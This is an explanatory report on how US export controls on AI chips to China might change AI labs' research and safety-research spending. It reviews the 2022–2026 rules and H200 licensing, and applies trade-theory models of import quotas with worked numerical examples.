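# How export controls on AI chips affect developers' research spending and safety research

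## What the chip controls restrict, and whom

Export controls on AI chips are government rules that ban the sale of certain processors to named countries or firms, or require a licence for it. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022 on national security grounds, because the chips that train commercial AI models can also be put to military use. For Chinese AI developers, the controls reduce the supply of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, run and study AI models) or make it more expensive. They protect the American competitors of these developers, whose own purchases they do not limit.

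The restricted party might spend more on research to get better models out of fewer chips, or it might spend less because research without chips yields little. The protected party might spend less now that its rival is weaker. Research spending here means money for better products, processes or models. The controls could also affect each side's safety research, which is work meant to lower the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. Safety research must be counted separately because a lab can raise its research spending while cutting safety research, or do the reverse.

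### What a lab does with its compute

To train a model, a developer runs a huge volume of data through it and repeatedly adjusts billions of numerical parameters to improve its outputs. The chips used for this perform many calculations at once, and only a few companies can make them, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Supplies of the chips, their packaging and their memory have struggled to keep pace with demand. American developers are therefore short of compute too, but because of the market rather than any legal limit.

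AI labs use their compute to serve customers and to do capability and safety research. Income from customers helps pay for the chips. Capability research includes the long training run behind a new model and the many smaller experiments that come before it. Safety researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, study their internal workings and try out training methods that make them more reliable. Safety and capability work overlap, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Labs seldom publish how much compute goes to each use.

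Largely the same chips can serve customers, run capability research and run safety research, so a lab that loses compute has to choose what to cut. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve customers, 36 for capability research and 4 for safety research. If a control removes 20 units, the effect on safety research depends on how the lab divides the cut. If it cuts every use in proportion, safety research keeps 3.2 units. If it spares both customers and safety research, capability research drops from 36 units to 16. If it cuts safety research first, that work ends and the other two uses lose a combined 16 units.

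A lab can also replace some compute by hiring engineers who make training more efficient. Its research budget may then grow even though it uses less compute.

### The US controls since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). BIS says the controls target China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them. The equipment matters because a ban on chips alone would leave China free to make its own.

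The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it combined fast processing with fast links to other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, slowed the links and kept selling to China under new model names. In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from the test, so slowing the links no longer exempted a chip. The test now used total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800.

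The October 2023 update also barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. It did not specify whether this covered renting chip time to such an entity, and the ambiguity allowed a rental business to grow. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips. In December 2024, another rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, extended US authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

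In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide framework that sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind the framework until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rescission also removed a control on model weights, the parameters of a finished model. Such a control stops an American developer from sending a trained model abroad but does not restrict anyone's access to chips.

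Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under the 2023 threshold. The chip has slow processing but fast memory, so it is better suited to running models for customers than to training them. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence to export it. By August the government had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

President Trump then announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, though two generations behind Nvidia's newest line. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use, or reduce the production capacity available to Americans.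 Buyers must pass screening, an independent laboratory in the US must test the chips, and the US government takes 25%.

The number of chips licensed for export has been a poor guide to the number delivered. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). The released records label the entries "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping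 powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His remark also covered Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

The delay was partly due to Beijing, which also restricts imports of the chip. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August under Chinese import licences, and that each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia booked $2.4 billion in revenue from licensed chips of the H200's generation in China. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts that at about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped all shipments of these chips to China, but gave no reason.

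Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either most of those chips had no buyer yet or the count is too high.

BIS also restricted the rental of computing power. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies with headquarters in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites a conversion to about 750 H100s or H200s, consistent with a TPP of 15,800 per chip. The limit applies across linked sites, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting its order among them. The rule also covers intermediaries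 that train or provide models for a Chinese company, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the US.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipments. BIS also maintains that the 2023 rule already covered rentals to Chinese firms. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts this claim with earlier BIS guidance, which put the service of providing computing power outside the regulations. The dispute matters for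 liability, but the effect on research depends on what developers did. Chinese developers did rent computing power, so between 2023 and late 2026 they had access to more of it than the list of forbidden chips suggests.

Smuggling widened the gap further. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Two days later, senators of both parties questioned him about it at a public hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Several bills are before Congress, including one that would let it block chip licences for China and another that would require location tracking in advanced processors.

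### Four groups with different stakes

The chip controls help some firms and hurt others in both China and America. Restricted developers, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, can't buy all the compute they want. Protected developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, compete with them. American chip suppliers, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, lose customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called China's $50 billion AI market "effectively closed to U.S. industry". Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei, gain the customers that Nvidia loses.

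The controls therefore hold back Chinese firms and protect American ones in the market for AI models. They have the opposite effect in the Chinese chip market, where they hold back Nvidia and protect Huawei, much as a tariff on American chips would.

Much of the public argument is about the second market. Huang says that a blanket ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, while sales would keep it dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered in January 2026 that China will build that industry regardless, and that chips sold in the meantime only give it "a big boost". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions. The two men disagree about whether access to Nvidia's chips slows Huawei down. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes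 with the labs that would use them. Even if Huang is right and Huawei's research budget doubles, it would be unclear whether Alibaba would spend more on better models, and even less clear what OpenAI would do.

Some firms both train models and design chips, including Alibaba, Baidu and, on the protected side, Google. If Alibaba responds to a control by spending more on chip design, its reported research spending will rise, even though none of the increase went into models.

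### Ban, quota and price rise

Economists would not expect these three instruments to have the same effect, and the US has used something like each of them.

Under a ban, a developer can't legally buy the chip and must use weaker, domestic, rented or smuggled chips instead. Chinese buyers face a ban on Nvidia's most advanced chips. A quota limits quantity. Buyers pay the usual price for each chip up to the limit and can't buy any beyond it. The 50% condition on the H200 is close to a quota, but the limit depends on American purchases. If US customers buy 400,000 chips, China and Macau can have 200,000. Individual licences set smaller, uneven limits within the overall one. BIS granted Tencent all of the 150,000 chips it requested, but granted Alibaba only 75,000 of roughly 950,000.

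The H200 ceiling differs from the quotas in trade theory, which usually limit how much of a finished product a foreign firm may sell to its rival's customers. The ceiling limits an input, and Alibaba may still sell as much AI as it can produce.

When a control raises the price of chips, a developer can still buy as many as it will pay for. The 25% charge on the H200 has this effect if Nvidia passes it on to buyers rather than absorbing it in its margin. If a developer pays the full 25% more per chip and buys 10% fewer chips, its bill is 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125 times the old one, so it spends 12.5% more and gets 10% less compute. If it bought 30% fewer chips, its bill would fall by 12.5%. A developer that spends more after a price rise may therefore be doing less research.

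The chip rules apply to a whole country and to companies headquartered there, whereas the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods, names individual firms. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* reports that in November 2026 the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company it had been investigating over possible export violations, and six others, with a presumption that it will refuse their licence applications. One of the six is an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and that a listing does not in itself prove a crime.

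Chinese firms that are not on the list can still buy chips, so they may gain on a listed competitor. Researchers can also study a listing's effects by comparing the listed firm with a similar unlisted one. They can't make this comparison for a country-wide rule, because it affects every Chinese developer at the same time.

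## Trade theory: import quotas and research spending

A country-wide rule allows no such comparison, so much depends on theory. The closest theory is about import quotas. Economists worked most of it out in the 1980s and 1990s, when American and European governments were pressing Japan and South Korea to limit their exports. In these models, a quota limits how much a foreign firm may sell in the home market, which protects a domestic firm. The two firms compete for the same customers, which may not be true of AI labs.

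Governments often justified the limits with the infant-industry argument that sheltered firms will use the time to invest and bring down their costs. Economists use the models to examine whether a profit-seeking firm would do that.

### Research first, competition second

Most of the models have two firms and two stages. Each firm first decides how much to spend on research that lowers its cost of making a unit. Then, knowing each other's costs, the firms compete for customers. Economists solve these models backwards. They first work out how the competition would go for every possible pair of costs, and then how much research each firm would choose if it foresaw the result.

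Research that lowers a firm's unit cost saves money on every unit, so it's worth more to a firm that sells more. It can also change what a competitor does later, and the effect of that change on the firm's return is called the strategic effect. For example, a firm that sells 100 units and lowers its unit cost by $1 saves $100 directly. Its total gain is more than $100 if the competitor responds by selling less, but less than $100 if the competitor responds by cutting its price.

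A firm whose competitor never reacted would increase research spending until the last dollar saved one dollar in production costs, which economists call the cost-minimising level. A positive strategic effect raises spending above that level, and a negative one lowers it below. Since a quota can stop the competitor from reacting, it can change research spending even if it doesn't reduce imports.

### When firms choose quantities

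In *The Impact of Tariffs and Quotas on Strategic R&D Behavior*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper that became a journal article in 1991, Reitzes (1989) assumed Cournot competition, in which firms decide how much to produce and the market sets the price. This assumption suits industries where firms commit to a volume of output well before they sell it.

Under free trade, a firm with lower costs produces more. Its competitor expects a fuller market and a lower price, so it produces less. This retreat benefits the firm that did the research, which makes the strategic effect positive, and both firms spend more than the cost-minimising amount. In Reitzes's notation, the domestic firm keeps adding research until

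R_y × y_v − C_v − a = 0

where R_y is the change in the firm's revenue when its competitor sells one more unit, y_v is the change in the competitor's sales when the firm does one more unit of research, −C_v is the saving in production cost, and a is the price of a unit of research. R_y and y_v are both negative, so their product, the strategic effect, is positive.

If the government sets a quota exactly equal to what the foreign firm already sells, neither firm has to sell less. Before the quota, a domestic firm that cut back on research would have lost sales to an expanding foreign competitor. Now the competitor can't expand, so the term y_v drops to zero and the domestic firm can reduce its research to the cost-minimising level without losing sales to the competitor. The foreign firm also has no reason to overspend on research, because lower costs no longer let it commit to selling more.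 Both firms do less research. The domestic firm's unit cost rises, it sells less, and consumers pay more for both goods.

A tariff has a different effect because the foreign firm can still sell any amount if it pays the tax. The domestic firm therefore keeps its strategic reason for research, and it can spread the cost over more sales. Reitzes compared a quota slightly below the free-trade level with a tariff that reduces imports by the same amount, and found that the quota lowers domestic research while the tariff raises it. The 25% charge is the closest to a tariff of the American conditions on the H200.

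The finding that both firms cut research is certain only when a steady equilibrium exists. Once the foreign firm has cut its research, it is a weaker competitor, and the domestic firm may be tempted to spend heavily and push the foreign firm's sales below the quota. If the temptation is strong enough, no steady pair of research budgets exists. The foreign firm then settles on one budget, while the domestic firm randomises between the cost-minimising level and a high, aggressive one. When it picks the aggressive level under a quota set at free-trade imports, it does more research than under free trade. Reitzes also showed that if each firm reacts to what the other did last period, their budgets follow a four-period cycle.

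### When firms choose prices

*Incentives for Cost Reducing Innovations Under Quantitative Import Restraints* (Costa Cabral, Kujal and Petrakis, 1998) examines the case where firms set prices and sell whatever customers order at those prices, which economists call Bertrand competition. The two goods in the model are similar but not identical, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers.

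Under free trade, a firm that lowers its costs through research cuts its price, and its competitor cuts its own price to keep customers. The competitor's price cut hurts the firm that did the research, so the strategic effect is negative. Both firms spend less on research than the cost-minimising amount, because somewhat higher costs commit them to less aggressive price competition.

A quota also removes the strategic effect in this model, but here that effect had reduced the foreign firm's gain from research. Under the quota, the foreign firm sells the same quantity whatever its costs, and the domestic firm ignores those costs when it sets its price. More research by the foreign firm no longer leads the domestic firm to cut its price, so the foreign firm raises its research to the level that minimises the cost of supplying its quota. This is why a quota has opposite effects on the restricted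 firm's research in the two models.

The protected firm's research falls in both models, but for different reasons. When the firms compete on price, the protected firm too stops worrying about provoking its rival, which on its own would increase its research. But it also raises its price, because customers who leave can't all go to the foreign firm. It then sells fewer units, so each dollar cut from its unit cost saves less money. With a loose quota, the drop in sales affects research more than the reduced worry about its rival does.

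*What Do Voluntary Export Restraints Do?* (Krishna, 1988) builds on Krishna's earlier work on price competition to explain how a quota that blocks no current imports can raise prices. The quota blocks the extra imports that would otherwise arrive if the domestic firm raised its price, so the domestic firm raises it. Demand for the foreign good then exceeds the quota, and the foreign firm raises its price too. Both firms can earn more than under free trade without any agreement between them.

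Krishna's example is the limit on Japanese car exports to the United States, which took effect in 1981 at 1.68 million cars a year, about 5% below existing imports. The price of Japanese cars rose by almost 20% in the first year. She cited an estimate that a 1% price increase reduces demand for these cars by about 1.57%, so a rise of around 3% should have been enough to cut sales by 5%. The larger rise fits her account but doesn't prove it, because other researchers found that Japanese firms also began to send better cars.

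The price effect depends on the two goods being substitutes. If they are complements, which customers use together, a higher domestic price also reduces demand for the foreign good. A quota at the free-trade level then never binds, and Krishna found that it has no effect.

Costa Cabral and colleagues assumed that under a quota the domestic firm announces its price first and the foreign firm follows, because the foreign firm earns more by waiting. They reported that their results on research also hold when both firms set prices at the same time, although the mathematics is harder because the domestic firm then randomises its price.

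Their results apply to research that makes production cheaper. Developers also spend on making products better, and firms may respond differently with that spending. *Quantity Restrictions and Endogenous Quality Choice* (Herguera, Kujal and Petrakis, 1994) stud

ied firms that choose quality before quantity, and found that a quota at or near the free-trade level leads both firms to lower their quality. This agrees with Reitzes's result for costs.

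### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with convenient numbers, and none of them is an estimate for the AI industry. The home market has one domestic firm and one foreign firm. If they charge p₁ and p₂, they sell

q₁ = 10 − p₁ + 0.5p₂ and q₂ = 10 − p₂ + 0.5p₁.

A firm that raises its price by $1 loses one unit of sales, half of which goes to its rival. Each unit costs $4 to make before any research. To lower that cost by $x, a firm must spend $x² on research, so the first $1 reduction takes $1 of research and the second takes another $3.

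Under free trade, when one firm's unit cost falls by $1, it cuts its price by about 53 cents, and its competitor responds by cutting its price by about 13 cents. The competitor's cut reduces the firm's sales by 0.067 units. At the best prices in this example, the firm's profit on each unit, in dollars, equals the number of units it sells, q. The lost sales therefore cost the firm 0.067q, and a further dollar off its unit cost is worth q − 0.067q = 0.933q. The research for a further small cut costs 2x per dollar of the cut. The firm chooses the x at which this cost equals the gain, which is x = 0.467q. If it ignored its competitor's reaction, it would choose x = 0.5q.

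In equilibrium, each firm sells 6.32 units at $7.37, lowers its unit cost by $2.95 and spends 2.95² = 8.69 on research.

Now the government limits the foreign firm to a quota Q. The foreign firm charges whatever price makes customers want exactly Q units. The domestic firm, which sets its price first, can work this out, and its own demand becomes

q₁ = 15 − 0.5Q − 0.75p₁.

If the domestic firm raises its price by $1, it now loses only 0.75 units of sales, because the foreign firm also raises its price instead of taking the extra customers. Each firm does the cost-minimising amount of research for the quantity it sells, so its research, x, is half that quantity.

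| Foreign firm's permitted sales | Research by restricted firm | Research by protected firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade, no quota | 8.69 | 8.69 | 17.37 |
| Quota at 100% of free-trade sales | 9.97 | 7.40 | 17.37 |
| Quota at 80% | 6.38 | 8.50 | 14.88 |
| Quota at 50% | 2.49 | 10.28 | 12.77 |
| Total ban | 0 | 13.63 | 13.63 |

With a quota at 100% of free-trade sales, the restricted firm does about 15% more research and the protected firm about 15% less. The domestic price rises from $7.37 to $8.53 and the foreign price to $7.95. The protected firm's sales fall from 6.32 to 5.44 units, or 14%. It lowers its unit cost by 7% more for each unit it sells, but this doesn't make up for the lost sales. Profits after research costs rise from 31.2 for each firm to 32.1 for the protected firm and 34.9 for the restricted one, so in this example the quota helps the foreign firm more than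 the firm it is meant to protect.

A tight enough quota reverses both research results. Cutting the unit cost saves the restricted firm less money when it may sell fewer units, and its research falls below the free-trade level once the quota is below 93% of free-trade sales. The protected firm gains customers who can't get the foreign good. At first these sales only replace those it lost by raising its price, and its research doesn't exceed the free-trade level until the quota is below 77%.

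Between 77% and 93%, both firms therefore do less research than under free trade, as in the 80% row. Even whether each firm's research rises or falls depends on how tight the restriction is compared with what the foreign firm would otherwise have sold.

Costa Cabral and colleagues derived the same pattern in general form. They concluded that a quota can produce the research gains described in the infant-industry argument only if it's restrictive enough. A loose quota makes the domestic firm less efficient relative to its competitor, so the protection is harder to lift later. They also found that the home country is always better off under free trade, because consumers lose more from higher prices than the domestic firm gains.

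If the same two firms chose quantities instead of prices, each would lower its unit cost by 0.533q under free trade, more than the cost-minimising 0.5q, and spend 9.29 on research. A quota at the free-trade level then leads to the unsteady case that Reitzes described. The restricted firm spends 9.11, while the protected firm spends 9.30 about seven times in eight and 7.91 otherwise, for an average of 9.13. Both firms still do less research on average, as his main result would suggest, but the drop is less than 2%. With these numbers, a loose quota has a much larger effect when firms set prices.

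### When both countries restrict

In the example so far, only one country restricts imports, and the restricted firm has no other market. Costa Cabral and colleagues defended leaving out retaliation by arguing that a mild quota raises the foreign firm's profits, so its government has little reason to object. This holds in the example even when the quota is 80% of free-trade sales, where the restricted firm earns 33.5, compared with 31.2 under free trade. At 50%, it earns only 26.2, so its government has a reason to retaliate.

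A model of restrictions in both directions has two identical markets, each home to one firm. Both firms sell in both markets, and a single research budget lowers a firm's unit cost in both. Lowering unit cost by x dollars now takes 2x² of research spending instead of x², so that doubling the market doesn't by itself make research more worthwhile. Under free trade, each firm lowers its unit cost by $2.95, as before, but now spends 17.37 on research to do so. Then both governments impose the same quota.

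| Quota in both countries, as a share of free-trade imports | Units sold per firm, both markets | Research spending per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Free trade, no quotas | 12.63 | 17.37 |
| 100% | 11.85 | 17.55 |
| 80% | 10.80 | 14.59 |
| 50% | 9.23 | 10.66 |
| No trade | 6.62 | 5.48 |

Each firm is now protected at home and restricted abroad. When quotas are set at the free-trade level, each firm exports as much as before but raises its price at home and sells less there, so its total sales fall by 6%. Its research also no longer risks provoking price cuts, so it lowers its unit cost by 7% more for each unit sold. These two changes nearly cancel, and research spending rises by 1%.

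The gain from avoiding a price war is limited because quotas remove the strategic effect completely once they bind. Tightening them further only reduces sales. A firm that loses exports wins some customers at home, but fewer than it loses abroad, because the two goods aren't identical and higher prices drive some buyers away altogether. In this example, mutual quotas reduce research once they fall below about 99% of free-trade imports.

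With the same two markets, if only one country bans imports, its own firm spends 23.0 on research and the excluded firm spends 3.3. The protected firm has its home market to itself and can still export. If the other country retaliates with its own ban, both firms spend 5.48. The first firm's research spending falls by three quarters, while the second firm's rises because it now has its home market to itself. Both spend far less than the 17.37 that each spent under free trade.

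The published models of two-way trade mostly assume that firms choose quantities, and they study tariffs or trade costs instead of quotas. In Leahy's (1991) *Import Protection as Export Promotion in Oligopolistic Markets with R & D*, two firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell in each of two countries. A tariff in one country raises the protected firm's home sales, which justifies more research, while its competitor does less. The protected firm also exports more, because the same research makes exported units cheaper. Krugman made a similar argument in 1984 with Japan's export success in mind, and Leahy put it in the two-stage form.

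If both countries raise their tariffs equally, research and exports fall in both. Before research adjusts, a firm in Leahy's model gains one unit of home sales from its own country's tariff for every two units of exports it loses to the foreign tariff, if the goods are perfect substitutes. It gains less at home if the goods are less alike. Each firm therefore sells less in total, which lowers its return on research.

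Dewit and Leahy, in *Strategic R&D Commitment and the Gains from Trade*, extended this work in 2016. Two identical firms sell an identical product in two countries and pay a cost t on each exported unit. In their notation, A is the highest price that any customer would pay minus the initial unit cost, and η measures how effective research is. With two-way trade, each firm lowers its unit cost by

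x = (4/9)η(2A − t) / (1 − (8/9)η),

and without trade by

x = ηA / (2 − η).

For example, if A = 10 and η = 0.3, the reduction x is 3.64 under free trade (t = 0) and 1.76 without trade. Research spending in the model is x²/(2η), so it is 22.0 with free trade and 5.2 without.

Part of this difference comes from market size and the rest from strategy. Each firm sells about 55% more under free trade because it has a second market. It also lowers its unit cost by a third more for every unit it sells, because more research makes its competitor produce less, an incentive that a firm without a competitor lacks. In the worked example where firms set prices, loose mutual quotas barely changed research spending because the loss of sales and the loss of the strategic effect nearly offset each other. When firms choose quantities, both losses reduce research.

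Dewit and Leahy describe this extra research as a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm overspends to hold the other back, and both earn less than if neither had done so. Profits are higher with no trade at all, so an innovative firm may welcome trade restrictions in both directions even though its research spending would fall.

They also found a range of trade costs in which two outcomes are stable. In one, firms trade and do a lot of research, which keeps their exports profitable. In the other, firms don't trade and do less research, so their costs stay too high for exporting. In the illustration this range is narrow, from t = 5.88 to t = 6.25. If a country raises trade costs above the range and then lowers them to somewhere inside it, trade and research may both fail to recover. The range disappears if firms choose research and output at the same time.

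### Evidence from protected American firms

Economists built these models well before anyone tested them directly. Earlier studies looked at imports instead of protection, and their results conflicted. According to the review in *Innovation through Protection* (Liebman and Reynolds, 2010), a study of 308 American manufacturers found that firms on average cut research in the short run when imports rose. Another study, of 20 industries over almost the same years, found that rising imports led to more research, but only in high-tech industries.

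Liebman and Reynolds studied protection itself, using safeguards, which are temporary tariffs or quotas for industries seriously harmed by fairly traded imports. The United States imposed them 19 times between 1975 and 2005, on products including steel, televisions, motorcycles and clothespins. Slightly over 280 firms benefited, of which 63 were public companies with research spending in a standard financial database. The economists compared these 63 with 522 other firms from the same industries, controlling for each firm's sales, cash flow and usual level of research, the state of its industry, and events that affected all firms in a given year.

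Under tariffs, research spending was 10.7% higher, which fits both Reitzes and Leahy. Under quotas it was about 6% lower, but the plausible range runs from a 17% decrease to a 6% increase. Liebman and Reynolds therefore report little evidence that quotas reduce research. But their data are also consistent with a sizeable reduction, such as the protected firm's 15% drop in the worked example.

The study's average may mix loose quotas with tight ones. In 1977 the US restricted footwear from Taiwan and South Korea. Producers there changed their designs to get around the limits, much as Nvidia later slowed the links on its chips, and shoes from other countries filled the gap. The 1998 quota on wheat gluten exempted several important US trading partners, including Canada and Mexico, which limited its effect. By contrast, steel imports from the countries under quota reached 102.9% of the permitted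 total in 1985, so the limits were holding some steel back. If loose quotas lower research and tight ones raise it, as Costa Cabral and colleagues predicted, one would expect an average close to zero. The study didn't estimate the two kinds separately, however, so this explanation remains a guess.

Firms' expectations about how long protection will last may also matter. Liebman and Reynolds draw on a 1999 model by Miyagiwa and Ohno in which protection is temporary. If firms expect it to end on schedule, a tariff encourages research, most strongly at the start, because an early discovery earns higher profits for longer. If they expect the government to extend protection for firms that fail to innovate, or withdraw it early from firms that succeed, both tariffs and quotas reduce research. In the data, the effect of tariffs didn't fade as the end date approached, possibly because the government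 renewed 11 of the 19 safeguards, which gave firms little reason to rely on an end date. American chip policy has been at least as hard to predict, as the changing rules for the H200 show.

In the same study, firms with unusually high research spending didn't respond differently from other firms. This makes the findings somewhat more relevant to high-tech industries, even though steel accounts for about a third of the cases. Neither tariffs nor quotas had a statistically significant effect on spending on plant and equipment, so protection may affect an AI developer's spending on research staff differently from its spending on data centres.

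An average can also hide differences between firms that are ahead and firms that are behind. Atalar (2025), in *Import Competition, Innovation, and the Cost of Protectionism*, models domestic suppliers competing with foreign ones for the same buyers. When trade costs rise, buyers become more willing to switch to a domestic supplier. Suppliers with worse technology than their foreign competitors then innovate more, while more advanced suppliers innovate less. This is likely because a supplier that is behind now has a realistic chance of winning the business, while one that is ahead would probably have won it anyway. If this carried over to AI, a protected American lab with a lead would innovate less, whereas Huawei, which is protected from Nvidia but behind it, would innovate more.

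Liebman and Reynolds could study only the protected producers, not the Taiwanese shoemakers or foreign steel mills whose sales the quotas limited. Their results therefore can't show whether a mild restriction leads the restricted firm to do more research, as the price-setting model predicts, or less, as the quantity-setting model predicts.

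## Races between labs that do not sell to each other

The import-quota results require that both firms sell to the same customers, that the government limits how much one of them may sell, and that research makes each unit cheaper to produce. AI labs under a chip control only partly meet these conditions. If the differences are large enough, a model of a pure race, in which the labs sell nothing to each other, describes them better.

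### Capping chips instead of sales

A chip control limits something a lab buys. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the controls are aimed at AI rather than semiconductors and work by cutting off China's access to compute.

Limiting a lab's chips differs from limiting its sales because labs keep finding ways to serve more customers with the same chips. Under a chip cap, such research lets the restricted firm sell more, while under a sales quota it only saves the firm money. The difference would hardly matter if every customer needed a fixed amount of compute. A chip cap would then fix the number of customers the firm could serve, so it would act as a sales quota in all countries at once.

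The earlier example of two firms competing on price gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose chips are the restricted firm's only production cost and it learns to serve 1% more customers per chip. Under a quota set at 80% of free-trade sales, the discovery saves the firm about 7 cents. Under a chip cap that allows the same sales, it brings in about 18 cents. At 50%, the figures are 8 cents and 25 cents. A tighter cap can therefore strengthen the case for efficiency research, but only up to a point. At 20%, the discovery is worth 15 cents under the cap, because the firm has so few customers that serving 1% more adds little revenue.

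Chips are also an input to research, so restricting them can discourage research as well as encourage it. The quota models hold the price of research constant, whereas a chip control raises it for the restricted party. In the worked example, if the price of research doubles for a firm with no competitor, its research spending falls from 13.63 to 5.48. That 60% drop is at the high end for AI, because labs also spend money on salaries, which a chip control doesn't raise. The size of the drop also depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Theory alone can't establish whether scarce chips encourage efficiency research more than they hinder it.

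The condition that research must cut production costs is less of a problem. Much AI research makes models better instead of cheaper, and *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) includes both kinds of research in one trade model. In that model, without taxes or network effects, research that makes customers willing to pay $1 more per unit is worth as much to the firm as research that cuts the unit cost by $1, because both widen the margin on every unit by the same amount. The two kinds differ when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, because better quality attracts users directly, while lower costs attract them only through lower prices.

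### Where American and Chinese labs meet

American and Chinese labs sell little in each other's home market. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking API access from there in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. China requires providers of public chatbots to register with the authorities.

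In 2026 the US government also briefly restricted foreign sales by an American lab, Anthropic. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the government sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before supplying its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person worldwide. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and the company's foreign employees from the requirement for the more specialised model. International access to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

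This licence rule was much closer to the quotas in trade theory than any chip rule was, but it limited an American firm. If the government had kept it, the rule would have restricted Anthropic in every foreign market and protected its competitors there, including Chinese labs.

American and Chinese labs can compete for the same customers in third countries. Their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can also reach users across the border. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that developers in both countries took up the major open models at similar rates right after release, whichever country the models came from, although growth levelled off earlier among American developers. Researchers in both countries also engaged with Chinese open models at roughly similar rates. Papers by company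 researchers showed only a modest preference for models from the home country.

American patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, two leading Chinese model families. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use the Chinese models without disclosing it, because patents go through legal review and mentioning a Chinese model might attract scrutiny. That's plausible given the papers, but American firms may also experiment with Chinese models and then build their products on something else. Neither papers nor patents measure sales, so they don't show how much revenue the two sides compete for.

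Open weights also weaken the link between chips and market share. When a company in Brazil downloads Qwen, it runs the model on its own or rented chips, so Alibaba needs no chips to serve it. A quota changes the protected firm's behaviour because the competitor can't expand to take its customers, but a cap on Alibaba's chips doesn't prevent Qwen from spreading. An American lab that raised its prices abroad could still lose customers to a free Chinese model, even though Alibaba might earn nothing from them.

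The threat depends on how good the free models are. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones within a year. Customers with routine work may accept a model that is a year behind, but those who need the best available may not.

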